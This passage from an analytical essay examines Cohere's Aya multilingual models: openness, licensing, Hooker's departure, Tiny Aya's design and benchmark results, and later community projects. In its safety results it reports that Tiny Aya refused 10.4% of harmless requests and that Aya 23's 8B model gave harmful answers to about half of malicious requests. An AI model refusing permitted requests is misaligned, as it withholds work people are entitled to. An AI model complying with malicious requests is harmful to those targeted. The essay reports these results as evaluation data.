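The paper describes Aya 23 as an experiment in depth versus breadth, but the lab changed the base model and the number of languages at the same time, so the table cannot separate the benefit of covering fewer languages from the benefit of a newer base model. The jump in mathematics suggests that the base model mattered a great deal. None of the three models had received dedicated multilingual safety training, although the lab had shown with Aya 101 that such training worked. The 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful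 answers to about half of the malicious requests.

The move to 23 languages shows a limit to the theory of change. Volunteers can write instruction data, but the data help only if someone has already paid to pretrain a model on the language. Aya 23 used about 55,000 of the volunteers' 204,000 pairs, leaving out roughly three-quarters of their work. Malagasy, the language with the most contributions, was not among the 23. Aryabumi and colleagues acknowledged that Command's pretraining underrepresented Asia and Africa, which had supplied most of the volunteers' work, and promised to address this in later Aya models. This is the low-resource double bind again, because speakers of these languages had now produced data but still lacked the compute to pretrain a model.

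Volunteers' role also changed. For Aya Expanse, the lab took training answers from a pool of other models, choosing the best for each request. It invited 110 "language ambassadors" from 45 countries to test and publicise the model.

### What was open, and to whom

Cohere For AI calls Aya "as much a protest against how research is done" as a technical contribution. Such a project can be open in four ways, and Aya did not stay open in all of them.

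Open participation means outsiders can do the work, as they did for the Aya Dataset. For Aya Expanse, however, outsiders mostly tested what the lab had built.

Open data lets others inspect and reuse what a model learned from. The Aya Collection is as freely licensed as the Aya Dataset, and Cohere has also released the multilingual instruction data behind Aya Expanse for download. It has not published the text it used to pretrain Command. Outsiders also could not freely repeat the whole method, because Cohere's terms forbid training on its models' outputs, though the lab received a special exception.

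All the Aya models have open weights, but Aya 101 was the last released under a permissive licence. The non-commercial terms introduced with Aya 23 also apply to the small Tiny Aya models of 2026. The Aya 23 paper gives no reason for the change. The most likely explanation is the change of base model. Aya 101 was built on mT5, which Google had released under Apache 2.0, whereas Aya 23 was built on Command, which Cohere sells. Cohere had already released the Command R weights under a non-commercial licence in March 2024. A permissive licence on Aya 23 would have given competitors a tuned version of Command for free.

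The restriction weakens the last step of the theory of change. Cohere For AI invited developers to build tools for their own communities on Aya's models, but only those who can do so without charging may build on the later models.

### Whether other labs followed

Hooker told Axios in 2024 that the "biggest goal" was for Aya's networks to set off "bottom up collaborations". A year later she told Fortune that the lab had chosen a badly neglected problem and "now everyone else is scrambling to catch up".

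Other developers have expanded their language coverage. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on language models for Portuguese, reports that the Chinese company Alibaba pretrained its 2025 Qwen3 models on text in 119 languages, and that Google's Gemma 3 supports more than 140. Qwen3 also has an Apache 2.0 licence, so by 2025 Alibaba was offering wider coverage than Aya 23 on freer terms. Supporting many languages does not guarantee good answers in all of them, but this was also true of Aya 101.

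The timing fits Hooker's claim but does not show that Aya was the cause. Alibaba and Google both had commercial reasons to seek users outside the English-speaking world, and Google had already covered Aya's 101 languages with mT5 years earlier. Hooker told Fortune that Aya "doubled the number of languages." This is true of open models tuned to follow instructions, where the previous leaders covered about 50, but not of language models in general.

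Open collaboration also had precedents. Volunteers in Masakhane, a network of African researchers founded in 2019, built translation data and models for their own languages. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that Hugging Face coordinated, released BLOOM in 2022 with 46 languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Vietnamese. Hooker told Fortune that her lab had offered some of the first AI models for those three languages. Aya's novelty was to apply this way of working to instruction data, in more languages and with more contributors.

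Reuse of the data is better evidence of influence. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle, included 100,000 examples from the Aya Dataset when it tuned its Tülu 3 models in 2024. It could do so because the dataset was public and permissively licensed. The dataset is Aya's most open product and the one with the clearest record of reuse.

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), which Hooker co-wrote, still found large gaps in AI ability and safety for languages outside a small dominant group. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) ranks languages by their readiness for AI, using digital infrastructure and economic conditions as well as AI resources. More training examples alone will not be enough for languages whose speakers lack that infrastructure.

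Hooker also challenged how the industry ranks models. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which she co-wrote, found that the site let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, choosing the best of 10 versions added about 100 points, enough to turn an even match into one that a model wins about 64% of the time. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the analysis and said any developer could submit more models for testing. The researchers had tested several private versions themselves, which supports part of that reply, but unlimited entries still favour companies that can afford to train many versions. Cohere had a stake in the dispute because its models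 compete with those of all three companies.

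## Hooker's departure in 2025 and Aya's direction since

On 11 August 2025, Hooker announced that she would leave Cohere the following month. Three days later, the company appointed Joelle Pineau, who had led Meta's fundamental AI research labs, as its first chief AI officer. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*, reported that Pineau would also oversee Cohere Labs.

Marzieh Fadaee succeeded Hooker as head of the lab. Fadaee had been a researcher there since 2023 and had co-authored the Aya 23 and Aya Expanse papers. Hooker stayed through September to oversee applications to the Scholars Program. BetaKit asked Cohere about its strategy for the lab, but the company did not reply in time for publication.

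Neither Hemmadi nor BetaKit reports why Hooker left, and her public statements are about what she wanted to build next. In the same weeks, according to BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team*, Kon became an adviser, the chief technology officer left and Cohere appointed its first chief financial officer. The timing does not show that any of these changes, or Pineau's arrival, prompted Hooker's decision.

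### Adaption Labs

Hooker next founded Adaption Labs, a San Francisco start-up, with Sudip Roy. At Cohere, Roy had been in charge of inference, the computation a model does when people use it. In BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*, Roy predicts that the next breakthrough "won't just be about larger models". In its job advertisements, the company promised "severe compute budgets".

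In February 2026 the company raised $50 million from investors led by Emergence Capital Partners (Kahn, 2026). Hooker's case to investors continued the argument of "On the Slow Death of Scaling". She told Kahn that most labs would not quadruple the size of their models each year because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture".

Companies usually adapt a model to a task by training it further, which changes its parameters, or by writing elaborate instructions for it. Hooker wants models to adapt as people use them, without changing the main model's parameters. One method uses a collection of adapters, small models that developers train separately on small datasets, and selects the right ones for each question to shape the large model's answer. Another adjusts the probabilities the model gives to possible next words to suit the task. The company also plans to vary compute with the difficulty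 of a problem.

These methods could make adapting a large model much cheaper, but someone must still pay to pretrain it. They would also struggle with languages missing from the pretraining data, which is why Aya 101 left out Wolof. Kahn describes research plans but reports no released model or test results. The funding shows that investors took Hooker's critique of scaling seriously, but it isn't evidence that her alternative works.

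### What the change could mean for Aya

After Hooker left, the lab may have continued Aya much as before, moved closer to Cohere's products under Pineau, made Aya one of several interests, or done some combination of these.

Work that began after September 2025 is the best test of whether Aya's direction has changed, because anything published soon after that date may reflect decisions made under Hooker. If the lab were moving closer to the company, it would probably focus more on languages that Cohere's customers use and less on those with few paying users. A wider agenda would harm Aya only if it took away researchers or compute. Showing that would require figures for the lab's staff and compute by project.

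### How Cohere Labs built Tiny Aya

The lab's main multilingual release since Hooker's departure is Tiny Aya (February 2026), a family of models with 3.35 billion parameters each. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model pretrained on 70 languages and lists 67 for the later stages. Ten of the 67 are African, including Hausa, Malagasy, Wolof and Zulu, whereas Aya 23 had none from sub-Saharan Africa. Even so, 31 of the 67 are in the European group, and none is indigenous to the Americas.

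The lab began with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. To keep it from breaking neglected languages into too many tokens, the team gave each language *i* a share *w* of the tokenizer's training text:

wᵢ = dᵢbᵢ / Σₙ dₙbₙ

Here *d* is a weight based on the distribution of the available data, and *b* is a weight for the group of languages that share a family and a script. The sum in the denominator makes the shares add up to one. The resulting tokenizer uses fewer tokens for Khmer, Telugu and Gujarati than the tokenizers of the rival models tested.

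The lab used the same groups to balance the 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text. By the usual approximation, training took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one-eightieth of the European compute threshold.

To build Tiny Aya's instruction-tuning data, the team translated existing datasets and rewrote some of the requests to sound more natural or fit local culture. For part of the data, three much larger models (Cohere's Command A, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3) each answered the same request, and Command A combined the best parts of their answers into one. Tiny Aya is cheap to train partly because it learned from models that Cohere and other developers had already paid to train.

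The team tuned one model on all regions and others on groups of regions. The regional models translated better but followed instructions less consistently and were less safe, so the team merged each of them with the global one. The simplest form of merging averages the two sets of parameters:

θ_merged = λθ_regional + (1 − λ)θ_global

λ ranges from 0 to 1, and a larger value keeps more of the regional model. The team tried several values and two more complex formulas, then chose the best result for each region. The regional releases are Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

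Hooker is one of the Tiny Aya paper's 26 authors and is listed as having since moved to Adaption Labs. She also co-wrote the papers behind the tokenizer and the method for choosing merges. Tiny Aya therefore continues her small-model research, but it gives little evidence of the lab's priorities after she left.

### Results on the lab's own tests

Salamanca and colleagues compared the global version of Tiny Aya with other small open-weight models. The translation scores are ChrF scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one. The other figures are percentages.

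| Test | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English, 66 languages | 43.5 | 38.9 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| School mathematics, 35 languages | 52.8 | 55.4 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| School mathematics, African languages only | 39.2 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 20.9 |
| Exam questions, 42 languages | 44.9 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
| Safe answers, average of 10 languages | 91.1 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
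| Safe answers, worst of 10 languages | 87.0 | 79.9 | 1.6 | 53.7 |

Of the models compared, Tiny Aya translates best and is far better at mathematics in African languages, but it trails on mathematics overall and on exam questions. The regional versions raise translation scores by an average of 5.5 ChrF points in South Asian languages and 1.7 in African ones. The translation test covers only languages that Tiny Aya supports, some of which the other models may not.

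Tiny Aya and Gemma 3 4B used similar amounts of pretraining compute, by the same approximation, so Tiny Aya's lead in translation probably comes from its data and design. Qwen3 4B used about seven times as much compute as Tiny Aya and beat it on exams and overall mathematics, but scored only 6.3% on mathematics in African languages. This supports Hooker's view that total compute is a poor guide to what a model can do in a particular language.

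Salamanca and colleagues go further and conclude that multilingual ability "does not have to scale with parameter count". Their comparison cannot establish this because it includes only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Testing the claim would require a larger model trained on the same data. When the lab ran such a test with Aya 101, the larger versions did better.

The safety results are good, but they depend on Command A, the model used to judge which answers were safe. Command A had also helped write Tiny Aya's training answers, under instructions to make them safe, so it may be biased towards answers that resemble its own. A low safety score also does not always mean that a model is dangerous. In Swahili, 91% of Qwen3 4B's answers were invalid and only 7% were unsafe.

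In a separate English test, Tiny Aya failed to refuse 15.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 44% for Gemma 3 4B, but it also refused 10.4% of harmless ones, compared with 3.6%. Merging made the regional versions safer, but they were still less safe than the global one. In its worst language, the regional version Earth gave safe answers 77.5% of the time, slightly less often than Gemma 3 4B.

On a test of social norms in local languages, at least one version of Tiny Aya beat Gemma 3 4B in 39 of 75 countries. The comparison favours Tiny Aya because it sets the best of several versions against a single rival. Hooker and her co-authors had criticised this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena.

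A compressed version of the model takes up 2.14 gigabytes and runs on a phone without an internet connection, producing about 32 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and about 10 on an iPhone 13. This could help people who cannot afford much mobile data, a problem Hooker raised in 2021. However, compression lowers quality more in languages with less text on the web, so some of the people who most need an offline model get a worse one.

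### An independent test of grammar

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested Tiny Aya and five other model families on grammar in 101 languages. Each of the 121,305 items is a pair of sentences that differ in one word ending, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

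The languages were sorted into four tiers according to the number of tokens each has in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest base model tested in each family, before instruction tuning.

| Base model | Up to 10⁷ tokens (36 languages) | 10⁷–10⁹ (20) | 10⁹–10¹¹ (38) | Over 10¹¹ (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya (3.35 billion parameters) | 62.1% | 74.1% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
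| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 65.0% | 82.9% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 66.7% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 3 (30 billion) | 63.3% | 81.1% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 68.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | 66.3% | 86.4% | 95.6% | 97.9% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that Tiny Aya "remains heavily skewed towards high resource languages" despite its developers' claims. Its accuracy differs by about 36 percentage points between the highest and lowest tiers. The other families have the same problem, with gaps of 30 to 34 points.

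The lowest tier is especially hard for Tiny Aya because it includes ancient languages such as Gothic and living ones such as Abkhaz, none of which is among the model's 70. Poor scores there are therefore little evidence of whether the model serves its own languages evenly. The second-lowest tier is a better test because it includes Gujarati and Welsh, which Tiny Aya covers, though it also includes Breton, which is not among the 70. Tiny Aya trails the next-worst model by seven points on this tier.

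The results show that good data has not made up for Tiny Aya's smaller size on this test. They do not show that it is bad for its size, since all five rival models in the table have more than twice as many parameters. The test covers only subject agreement in verbs and participles, and Chen and Jumelet caution against extending the results to grammar in general. Comparing models of similar size only on Tiny Aya's own languages would be a fairer test of the lab's claim.

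### Reasoning and community projects after Hooker

In September 2026 the lab published a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Most write these steps in English even when the user writes in another language, so people who don't read English cannot check them. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Tiny Aya to reason in the user's language.

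The researchers translated English reasoning into 44 other languages, with up to 5,000 examples in most of them. They mixed it with a much larger amount of English reasoning and ordinary instruction data in 67 languages. The instruction data included the Aya Collection, so the project still uses material that volunteers helped create. On six tests, the model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages. It also learned to do so in languages for which its training data had no reasoning examples.

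Hooker is not among the paper's eight authors, and the work builds on a model released months after she left, so it is stronger evidence than Tiny Aya that the lab has continued her multilingual programme. However, all the reasoning in other languages is translated from English, and Hooker had criticised datasets for relying on translation in this way. For a comparison with other models, the researchers added a phrase to each request to encourage reasoning in the user's language, so users may see more English without it.

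Outsiders are still involved, but their role has changed. After releasing Tiny Aya, the lab ran a research programme in which teams built on the model with mentors from Cohere. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) describes 13 projects. One team built an Android system that lets the model operate other software on the phone in response to requests in dozens of languages. Another made an offline voice assistant for children.

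Three projects examined safety and culture. One found that safety results changed markedly when users mixed languages in a conversation, as many bilingual people do. Each request in the lab's main safety test is in one language, so the test could miss such failures. Another team found signs that harmful behaviour learned in one language can carry over to others, though the effect varied greatly between language pairs. A third found that models often relied on superficial cultural cues and changed their behaviour when language and location pointed to different countries. The company's summary gives no measurements for these findings.

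The Tiny Aya paper lists only authors from Cohere and Cohere Labs, whereas the Aya Dataset paper lists many from the community. Dozens of people, some of them Cohere staff, checked lists of common words for Tiny Aya, but volunteers did not write a new dataset for it. Outsiders now mostly study and adapt a finished model instead of helping to make one.

The community has also remained a way for people to get jobs at Cohere. In December 2026 the company profiled Irem Ergun, who had joined the community about four years earlier and now works at Cohere. Ergun mentored one of the Tiny Aya projects.

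### Ties to Cohere's business

Under Pineau, Cohere planned to use feedback from early installations of North, its product for building AI agents, to improve its models. Pineau told Hemmadi this was work for Cohere's research team, and Hemmadi separately described the lab as working on fundamental problems with outside researchers. Pineau's oversight gives Cohere a way to bring the two kinds of work closer together, but does not show that it has done so. Tiny Aya lists Pineau and three Cohere founders as authors, but Aya Expanse had also listed those founders when Hooker led the lab.

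The languages chosen for Tiny Aya suggest that the project is not under commercial control. Cohere's translation model, released in August 2025, covered 23 languages, while Tiny Aya covers many more, including several whose speakers are unlikely to be major customers. Cohere also promised "an independent, high-impact research agenda" in an advertisement for a senior researcher. However, Tiny Aya's non-commercial licence still protects the company's business.

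Some of Cohere's other multilingual research is more closely tied to its commercial market. In May 2026 Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Montreal, announced a joint project with Cohere to test how well models handle languages and cultures, starting with French in Quebec. The partners linked the project to AI use in businesses and the public sector. French is one of the best-resourced languages, so this work does little for the speakers Aya set out to serve.

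Larger changes may follow from Cohere's September 2026 agreement to combine with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach is to become Cohere's chief research officer once the deal closes. Cohere said it would keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Riehl reports no change to the lab's leadership or budget, and the deal still needed regulatory approval when the companies signed it.

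In November Cohere pledged to spend C$4 billion on research and development and create 1,500 jobs, alongside a C$1.6 billion investment from the Canadian government, according to MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026). The share of the research money spent on languages with little commercial value would be a good measure of Aya's place in the company.

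### Research on the future of work

The lab has also started studying how AI affects jobs. Its research page lists Cohere's *Future(s) of Work* beside the Aya models. One result is Cohere's *The Agentic Task Ecosystem (ATE)*, a dataset of nearly 700,000 automation tools meant to help identify which parts of jobs are being automated. Cohere Labs' *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap* argues that policymakers need better data on how AI affects workers.

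Cohere has advertised a full-time post at the lab, *Research Fellow (1-Year)*, to study technology, work and economic change. The lab has broadened its agenda, but the reasoning study and community projects show it was still working on Aya well into 2026.
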